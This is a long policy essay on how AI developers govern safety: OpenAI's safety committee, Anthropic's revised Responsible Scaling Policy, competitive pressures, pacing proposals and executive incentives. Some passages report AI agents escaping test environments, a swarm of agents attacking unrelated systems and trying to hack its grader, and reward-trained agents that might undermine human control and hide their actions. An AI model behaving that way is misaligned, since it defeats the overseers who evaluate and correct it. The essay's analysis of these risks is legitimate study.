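OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has had the power to delay the company's releases since September 2024, but it has no well-known veto. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a delay until the company put particular safeguards in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

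A possible example is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own researchers' concerns. The committee may have pressed for the delay, agreed to it, or only heard about it, and each possibility would imply something different about the committee's strength.

Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee who helped pioneer the training of AI models from human feedback, joined the committee that same month. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He called these numbers a rough way to express his beliefs, not the output of a model.

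Christiano gave two main reasons for his alarm. First, OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Each improvement could then produce more and better automated researchers, which would make further improvements, perhaps too fast for safety work to keep up. Second, developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents suggested that this danger was more than theoretical. Agents had left their test environments during 2026, so what OpenAI's overseers would do about such behavior was a practical question. He was speaking only for himself, though, and did not describe any action by the committee.

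Christiano did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion." He argued that developers can strengthen their safeguards without waiting for anyone, slow down if they have to, and share evidence about the dangers. He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behavior and results they can verify.

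His appointment put someone who is openly worried about catastrophe on the committee that can stop a release. He is one member and can be outvoted, but he could also resign and say why. OpenAI would find it hard to dismiss such a resignation as a misunderstanding, because he has already told people to judge the company by what they can verify.

The committee's authority might not last, either. It rests partly on the agreement that OpenAI made with state attorneys general in October 2025. Fortune (2026) quoted a scholar of these structures who would not be surprised if OpenAI had trouble going public at a good price and asked to modify the agreement. The attorneys general could refuse, but if a safeguard lowers a company's value, its owners have a continuing reason to ask for changes.

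### Tallarita's case against relying on boards

Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, concluded from the 2023 crisis that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a board to "pull the plug," and that only governments could manage a risk of this size. Corporate governance might help during a transition, according to Board Agenda's summary of his article in the *Harvard Business Review*.

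Tallarita believes a company serious about a social purpose has to restrain both its investors and its executives, as OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust were meant to do. But he thinks unusual structures struggle to contain the profit motive for long. He borrows the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. It means, roughly, that people who care only about profit can outbid people with scruples for control of a company, so control tends to pass to them over time.

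Tallarita adds that independence isn't enough. A director with no shares and no friends in management has no reason to side with the company, but no particular reason to work hard for the public either. He suggests outside scrutiny of the board's decisions and rewards tied to the social goal. Where possible, companies should also try to make safety profitable, so that directors have less financial pressure to resist.

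He also wants these boards to have more "cognitive distance" from the developers, meaning a greater difference in how the two groups see the risks. He thought the board that fired Altman may have had too many AI experts, and that its more conventional replacement might also have too little distance. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made a related point about Anthropic in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). She described a Silicon Valley bubble in which people sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. A director who shares that belief could vote for every launch in good faith.

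This advice partly conflicts with Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic's trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. A former central banker is independent of AI developers but may not notice when a safety test is badly designed. Specialists would notice, but many have worked at these companies and share their assumptions. A board could include both, and it would help if the outsiders had expert staff who didn't report to the chief executive.

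A board does most of its useful work when it decides whether to train a model, how to guard it and when to release it. Tallarita is right that a board can't do much once a model has escaped human control, but these decisions come earlier. His argument is stronger on whether directors will act in time, and on rival companies, since even a perfect board governs only its own company.

### Does the structure make any difference?

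The report *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compared the business structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. All three companies say they want to benefit humanity, but Lévesque concluded that they follow the market and settle "any tensions in favor of financial interest." She put this down largely to the cost of AI, because a company that has to keep raising money for computers can't easily displease its funders.

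If three such different structures lead to the same conduct, structure may not matter much. But competition for the same customers, engineers and investors could also hide a modest effect of governance. Comparing one company's decisions before and after a change in its structure would be more informative. OpenAI has changed its structure enough times to make this possible, though its models, rivals and finances were also changing.

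The phrase "any tensions" is also too strong. OpenAI gave up sales when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic paused its own releases soon afterward. But these delays don't strengthen the case for boards, because as far as the public accounts show, researchers and executives made the decisions, and a company with an ordinary board could have done the same. Outsiders can't tell whether the executives would have been as careful without a trust or committee above them.

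### What a lack of vetoes tells us

Defenders of boards and trusts reply that these bodies exert most of their influence in private, and that a public veto is a sign that earlier conversations failed. A committee that asks for another month of testing and gets it need not announce this, and executives who expect a refusal may never propose the launch.

Many boards influence decisions quietly, without vetoing anything, so the number of vetoes is not enough to judge them by. But a committee that approves everything would also veto nothing, and its members could claim the same quiet influence.

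A made-up example shows how much a lack of public vetoes should lower your confidence that a committee is strong. Suppose you think a committee is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong committee has a 20% chance each year of a veto that becomes public, since it settles most disputes privately. A weak one has a 2% chance. If there is no public veto, the probability that the committee is strong falls from 50% to about 45% after one year, 40% after two, and 27% after five.

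A year or two without public action is therefore only slight evidence that a committee is weak. A longer silence is stronger evidence, unless even strong committees almost never have to act in public. Silence would count heavily against a committee after a launch that outside testers had called dangerous, but it would count for little in a year when every model passed its tests easily, because the committee would have had nothing to veto.

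It would be better to ask these bodies for evidence that a weak one couldn't supply. Each year, the SSC could publish how many releases it had reviewed, how many it had changed or delayed, and the longest delay. These figures wouldn't reveal trade secrets, and Kolter's concern for confidentiality hardly applies to them. Anthropic already has a natural place for such figures in the trust's commentary, which closes the company's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Anthropic plans to publish the report every year.

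### Safety teams the chief executive cannot dismiss

Even determined directors depend on what they hear from inside the company. Caputo found that at OpenAI in 2024, the board was supposed to check the chief executive using information from people the chief executive had chosen. The chief executive appointed the internal Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, its members rotated yearly, and OpenAI's framework gave them no protection against removal. If the team testing models found a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

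Caputo's solution borrows from independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank funds itself with interest on the securities it owns. A president therefore can't easily make it stimulate the economy before an election. Similarly, Caputo would have the board ratify appointments to the safety bodies and would protect their members from dismissal. The bodies would report directly to the board, and their funding, set aside by the company, would not depend on its growth.

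The proposal addresses a real problem. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who dispute its stated reasons. Whoever is right, their colleagues may now hesitate to contradict management. Protected staff could also have helped the directors in 2023. If Altman was misinforming the board about safety, as Toner says, a team that didn't depend on him could have alerted the directors much earlier and given them documents to show the staff and the public.

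But a safety team's protection is weaker than that of the Federal Reserve's governors, which Congress wrote into law and a president can't repeal alone. A company's board can abolish the team's protection at its next meeting, perhaps at the chief executive's request. The protection would be more durable in the company's charter or in an agreement with a regulator, like the one that supports the SSC's powers. The team's pay matters too, because someone whose savings are mostly in company stock has a personal reason to approve a launch, even with a guaranteed job.

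A chief executive who can't fire a safety team can still work around it, for example by leaving its members out of meetings or giving them two days to test a model. A protected team therefore also needs guaranteed access to models and enough time to examine them. Caputo accepts that such bodies would slow decisions and use resources that could otherwise go toward the benefits of AI. He notes that American courts have become more hostile to independent agencies on similar grounds. A protected team can also be wrong, so the board should be able to dismiss its members for a stated cause, including poor judgment.

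Sharma's advice to boards would fill some of these gaps. He wants a company to specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and who can override it, and to record the reasons before the release. He also wants the chief financial officer to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. The safety team will have little real power to delay a release if doing so would cause a financial crisis.

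Anthropic could probably afford such a pause. By Mowshowitz's account, it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had $131 billion on hand. Delaying one new model would not stop all its sales, but even three months without any sales would leave it with most of its money. However, it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, which makes sense only if its sales keep growing quickly. A safety team could therefore win one three-month delay and find it much harder to win a second.

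## What does competition do to a company's safety commitments?

Anthropic has enough cash to wait three months, but it can't make OpenAI or Google wait too. Executives who would accept a safeguard for the whole industry may therefore refuse to adopt it alone.

### When a company can afford to go first

A small model with purely illustrative numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a developer is considering an extra month of testing for help with biological weapons. The testing brings the company a benefit *b*, such as a lower chance of a disaster that would ruin it, and costs *c* to carry out. If its rival doesn't do the same, the company also loses *L* in market position. Call the chance that the rival matches *p*. The company adopts the safeguard if

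*b* − *c* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 0

Let *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *L* = 5. The testing is worth doing in itself, since *b* is greater than *c*. But if the rival has a 50% chance of matching it, the company expects to lose 2.5 in market position and ends up 0.5 worse off on average. It will adopt the testing only if *p*, the probability that the rival matches it, is above 0.6.

A law that applies to both companies might raise *p* to 0.95, and adopting the testing would then bring a gain of 1.75. An industry agreement might raise *p* only to 0.7, because members can cheat or leave, but adopting would still bring a gain of 0.5. A company with a long lead has less to fear from its rival. If *L* were 1, the company would adopt the testing even if it were certain that its rival would not.

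The model makes agreements look more workable than they are because it leaves out what a company can gain by skipping the safeguard while its rival adopts it. Suppose the company would gain 5, the same amount its rival would lose. Skipping is then worth 5*p* and adopting is worth 5*p* − 3, so skipping is always better by 3, however much the company trusts its rival. Only an expected penalty of more than 3 would make adopting the better choice. A law therefore needs fines that companies expect to pay, as well as rules that cover everyone.

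Real developers also have more than one rival. Suppose there are four, each deciding independently and each able to inflict the full loss alone. Each would have to be about 88% likely to match for there to be a 60% chance that all four did. Also, most victims of an engineered virus would have no connection to the company, so *b* understates the safeguard's value to society.

On the other hand, a company may raise *p* by going first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this tactic but doubts the larger strategy. Anthropic stays at the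 frontier partly so that others will copy its safety practices, but its presence there also gives them a reason to race on capability. If the industry's best practices are still inadequate, as he thinks, then spreading them isn't worth the added racing.

### Anthropic's promise and its footnote

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to publish a policy that tied each dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. In this Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), each set is called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly for later. It called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

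The 2023 policy had an exception that was easy to miss. According to a GovAI footnote, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic made the exception much broader. It could now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate the danger.

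The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists other changes to the policy. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had made teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. On 14 May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It first put ASL-3 into effect that month.

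Each change came with a plausible technical reason. For the change concerning insiders, Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and much less from theft. It also added thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research. Still, when a company adjusts a requirement in the month it takes effect, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or giving in to competitive pressure.

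### What changed in 2026

Version 3.0, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic has revised it four times since, and version 3.4, from July 2026, was still current in early December.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | An implied promise to pause, with an exception for unprotected rivals | A duty to delay only in certain competitive situations; otherwise Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause |
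| ASL-3 protections | Required | Required |
| Security against theft by hostile states | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Planned for two levels above current capabilities | Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Account of overall risk | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |

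The ASL-3 protections include classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers, limits on access, and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. Anthropic promises to keep these protections or better ones whatever its rivals do. The rewrite therefore did not weaken the safeguards on existing models, but it removed the promise about future models, which would be much more expensive to safeguard.

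The goals in Anthropic's Roadmap are weaker than requirements, because Anthropic describes them as public targets rather than "hard commitments" and grades its own progress. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people or models.

The Risk Reports are a bigger improvement. Anthropic has to use them to estimate the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and to explain why the benefits justify going ahead. It also has to admit when a model poses significant risk, even if rival models are just as dangerous.

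Anthropic has to meet stricter conditions when it justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals. If it judges that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry and argues that its own models add little to that risk, its report must describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to get the risk regulated. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the comparison with rivals plays "a major role" in the decision, and the policy leaves such questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

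Since February, the trust has gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers. But it cannot veto changes to the policy, because the board only has to consult it before making them.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Anthropic's central argument for the rewrite is the same as the one in the model. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

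Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. Its capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial left the question open, and by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that no company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, describes SL5, a security standard meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

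Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who now works at Anthropic, led the rewrite and defended it at length. According to GovAI, he said the biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause, and argued that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". GovAI also describes a less obvious argument for the rewrite, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deceive itself. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a pause, the staff testing it would be under pressure to conclude that it hadn't.

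Later events give that argument some support. On 10 November 2026, days before its shares went on sale, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It might have found this much harder to disclose if doing so could have forced it to stop work.

*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a techtrenches.dev blog post, argues that only one line of the 2023 policy truly bound the company, and that the rewrite replaced this "brake" with goals Anthropic grades itself on. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise, so it had far less to lose by pausing than it does now.

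Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred that Anthropic drop it, because they doubted it would ever pause and thought using the exception would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since a broken promise would have attracted scrutiny that a candid report won't. They also worry that other companies will copy Anthropic in dropping the promise but not in publishing Risk Reports.

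The charge that Anthropic broke its promise is partly fair. Anthropic never refused to pause when its policy required it to, and the policy included the exception from the start. But many people understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic did little to correct them while it benefited from their trust. Anthropic also gave up the promise unusually early, because it expected that keeping it would become too burdensome, and did so before it had to bear that burden.

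The collective action argument is strong for the most expensive safeguards, such as protection against hostile states, but much weaker for inexpensive ones. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither would weaken Anthropic's market position much, so it could make these commitments even if its rivals didn't.

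### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have given themselves similar leeway. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

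Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework had a looser clause. It presented the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said DeepMind's own use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It set no procedure for deciding whether they had. OpenAI's clause is better because it requires the company to announce what it is doing. But if all three companies watch each other, one careless release could give each of them an excuse to relax its safeguards, and each could then cite the others.

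Anthropic's latest version tries to make competition strengthen its commitments by promising to become stricter if rivals behave well. The two strongest promises apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any single safeguard that a competitor has shown to be better and that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

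These promises commit Anthropic to being careful when it would lose little by doing so. *L* is small when Anthropic has a clear lead, and *p* is close to 1 when every rival is already careful. Neither promise covers a close race against rivals with uneven safeguards, the situation that originally worried Anthropic and that it is probably in now. In other circumstances, the policy states only that Anthropic may pause.

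One way to cross the threshold Anthropic met in November is for AI to double the rate of progress, so that a year brings what would normally take two. If models usually improve by a factor of 9 a year, counting both computing power and better methods, they would have to improve by a factor of 81. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based its finding on the models it expects to build, and said that its newest released model probably hadn't crossed the threshold. When a future model does, the policy requires an outside review of any Risk Report so heavily redacted that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic might have had to stop until its safeguards were ready.

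In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's earlier evidence, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. So removing the penalty for admitting that a model had crossed the threshold didn't make it easy to tell whether one had.

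Competition also limits what the public can check. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. This is a reasonable compromise if the redacted details would speed up a rival, but readers have to trust METR on the question that most affects how fast AI will advance.

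### Anthropic asks everyone to slow down

By June 2026, Anthropic supported a pause in AI development, but only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). In September, its chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026).

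His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

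Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, mainly China.

The first step is the only one Anthropic promised to take regardless of what others did. It would also make the second step possible, because companies will doubt any promise to slow down that nobody can verify. Evaluators inside every company would raise *p* by showing each one that the others were keeping their word. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, even if the companies mean well.

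Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was driving a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He objected to letting the industry police itself. A limit that slows every company equally tends to keep them in the same order, which benefits the leader. This doesn't make the limit a bad idea, but it's a good reason to have someone else set it.

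Anthropic wasn't visibly slowing down when Amodei published his appeal. METR estimated in early November that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the appeal came in the middle of the 11 weeks METR was studying. A company that competition keeps from slowing down alone might behave this way, but so might one that doesn't mean what it says.

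The second essay, of 30 November, is better evidence, because by then Anthropic had begun to make sacrifices for safety. Besides delaying training by six weeks and pausing general releases, it had moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that these included several of its most senior leaders in capabilities research. The pause in releases will last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve, and the company will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied by January. If its lead over the next company is three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of it.

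Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees this as a small first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself without human guidance. The policy directly limits the process that alarms him most.

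None of these steps depends on what competitors do, so they are unilateral commitments, though fragile ones. Amodei called them first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalize. On 2 December Anthropic still listed the July version of the RSP as current, so the waiting period was not yet part of the policy. As far as the public documents show, executives could shorten the period without the board's approval.

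These steps can fit the model even though Anthropic went first without a law or an agreement, because rivals had become more likely to match it. OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the heads of two competitors had welcomed the idea of pacing. A company in the lead also has a smaller *L*. The steps are therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were behind, or if its rivals were openly speeding up. Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he wants Congress to require restraint from everyone.

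### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the same day, OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to agree on the limits together and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. OpenAI didn't promise to stop at a limit unilaterally.

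Companies that agree to a shared limit need a common way to measure their models. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 on some text is, on average, as uncertain about the next word (strictly, word fragment) as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Models with lower perplexity predict text better and tend to be more capable. Perplexity is attractive for an agreement because an outsider could run every company's model on the same hidden text and compare the results.

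Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he had serious objections to a limit on perplexity. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that a company could easily game it. A limit would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

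The last objection is the most worrying because, if Christiano is right about the dangers of training agents to seek reward, a limit on perplexity could shift competition toward that more dangerous kind of training. A better agreement would probably combine several measures, including tests of what models can do, though the results would be more open to dispute.

An industry standards body would also be useful because somebody would have to run the tests and settle disputes. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, already lets companies share safety practices, but it can't stop a member's launch. Anthropic's RSP gives a larger role to standards organizations and auditors. In the short run, they might review developers' safety arguments and enforce high standards by voluntary means. In the longer run, Anthropic thinks it would probably be best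 for third parties to oversee every relevant developer, perhaps under national laws that countries would try to harmonize.

A voluntary body can raise *p* by reporting honestly on which companies are keeping the agreement. But the penalties it can impose, expulsion and bad publicity, may not deter a company that stands to gain a large share of the market by cheating. A body that depends on its members for money and access will also find it hard to punish the biggest of them. It would work better with its own funding and a duty to publish violations, and better still if regulators could act on its findings.

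### What Anthropic tells investors

A prospectus is a useful check on a company's promises, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's S-1, the version filed in October 2026, suggests that the company didn't expect to slow down much on its own. In his summary, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but wanted other forms of pacing to apply to the whole industry. He also thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. But Anthropic did warn that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) singled out that line from the more usual warnings.

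A delay of a few weeks matters more to a fast-growing company than to a mature one. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz described as a disappointing result for a company that had struggled against OpenAI. If growth at that rate stopped for six weeks and then resumed, revenue would stay about 16% below where it would otherwise have been. The actual cost of Anthropic's delay should be smaller, because existing models go on selling and the next one was months from launch.

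Anthropic's spending is also hard to cut. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts the company's fixed commitments to buy computing power with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. The commitments total roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. They presumably fall due over many years, and Anthropic expects to be far bigger by then. Even so, its executives now have a stronger reason to avoid long delays than they had when they wrote the first RSP.

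The biggest conflict is over AI that improves itself. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", so that its models increasingly do the work of building their successors, and it told investors that it would lose to rivals otherwise. A month later, its chief executive asked Congress to limit the speed of the same process. The two positions are compatible if the limit applies to everyone, since no rival could then go faster. Companies also tend to overstate business risks in a prospectus because they fear lawsuits if they leave one out.

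Without a law or agreement, Anthropic will have to choose between its safety commitments and keeping up with rivals. Amodei has called the 14-day wait an experiment that may get longer, but an investor who believed the prospectus would expect the wait to get shorter once a rival pulled ahead.

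## Do executives and employees have reason to choose caution?

A few executives will mostly decide whether Anthropic lengthens or shortens its 14-day wait, though staff who might protest or quit will have some influence. Each of them stands to gain or lose from the decision.

### What a chief executive stands to lose

Anthropic paid Dario Amodei $17,958,298 for 2025, mostly in stock and options, according to *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026). His salary was $654,167. The total is ordinary for the head of a big American company. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026) put the average for S&P 500 chief executives at $22.8 million.

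His shares matter far more. He owns about 240 million of them, worth roughly $25 billion at the closing price on 30 November 2026. A 1% fall in the price costs him about $255 million on paper, or 14 years of pay at the 2025 rate. A delay could therefore make or lose him a great deal of money, depending on how investors react. When the shares rose 15.9% on the day Anthropic announced its pause, his stake gained about $3.5 billion.

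Still, someone with $25 billion can lose a tenth of it without having to live differently, and Amodei has made a non-binding pledge to give away most of his wealth. Money probably influences hired executives more if they are still making their fortunes. A leader without shares doesn't necessarily go slower, either. Sam Altman received no stake when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and OpenAI has competed about as hard as its rivals.

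Personal beliefs can also encourage either caution or speed. A chief executive who thinks AI is dangerous has a reason to slow down, but one who also thinks his company is the most careful has a reason to stay ahead. Anthropic once said that "you can't do safety from second place." *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei later accepted that the company could have handled this better.

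A good reputation helps a company recruit and sell, so executives have some reason to protect it. But fame has put some of them in physical danger. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home (the man accused pleaded not guilty), and Anthropic spent $2.7 million on Amodei's personal security in 2025. Such threats might make executives think harder about public fears, but they could just as easily make them avoid their critics.

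Legal liability is a weak deterrent. Courts rarely second-guess executives' honest business decisions, and large companies usually insure their leaders against lawsuits. California's SB 53 penalizes the company rather than its chief executive. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

### Does anyone pay executives for safety?

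None of the five developers is widely known to have tied its chief executive's pay or promotion to safety results. Reuters reported that in 2026 Anthropic's board promised Dario and Daniela Amodei more stock, some of it conditional on their staying and some on the public offering. An award for going public gives executives a reason to avoid anything that might upset a listing, such as a long pause. Anthropic announced its pause within two weeks after the listing, and outsiders can't tell whether the award affected the timing.

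Part of Sundar Pichai's stock awards at Google's parent company has depended on how Alphabet's shares perform against those of other large companies. Mark Zuckerberg takes a salary of one dollar, so his wealth depends almost entirely on Meta's share price.

Microsoft has shown that a technology company can reward its leaders for something similar. In 2024, after Chinese hackers had read US officials' email through its systems, the company based a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses on cybersecurity.

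A safety bonus would do little to influence a founder. A 0.02% rise in Anthropic's share price would be worth as much to Amodei as a $5 million bonus for a good safety record. A bonus could matter more to a hired executive such as Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, who earned $720,250 in 2025, or to the managers who decide how long testing lasts.

A bonus for a year without incidents rewards managers for not looking for incidents. Bonuses would work better if they depended on things an outsider can check, such as whether the company gave evaluators the promised time and fixed the problems they found. The board could also hold back part of each executive's stock for several years, and cancel it if the company turned out to have broken its safety framework. This would give executives a reason to think about harms that appear after a launch.

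### Founder control protects careful and reckless leaders alike

Anthropic's public investors could not vote Amodei out if they tired of its delays, because the founders' special share carries more votes than theirs. This protection helps a cautious leader, but Zuckerberg has much the same protection at Meta, so shareholders who thought he was releasing dangerous models could not remove him either.

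The two companies differ in who else can dismiss the chief executive. Directors chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could remove Amodei if they all agreed, whereas Zuckerberg can replace any director who opposes him. The best arrangement for safety is probably one in which an independent body can dismiss the chief executive but investors can't. OpenAI's Foundation comes fairly close to being such a body.

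Founder control looks worse across the whole industry than at a single careful company. If five founders each control a developer, and each has an independent 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all five are careful is only 33%. One reckless developer may be enough to cause a disaster. Founders who start out careful can also change their minds and still keep their votes. Giving ordinary shareholders control wouldn't necessarily help, though, since they might push all five developers toward faster releases.

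### Anthropic's refusal to the Department of Defense

In 2026 Amodei faced an expensive choice between a principle and a powerful customer, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans."

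Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defense contractors could no longer use Claude for the department's work either.

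The department argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, because the company could alter the model's safeguards and one of its executives had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that this raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

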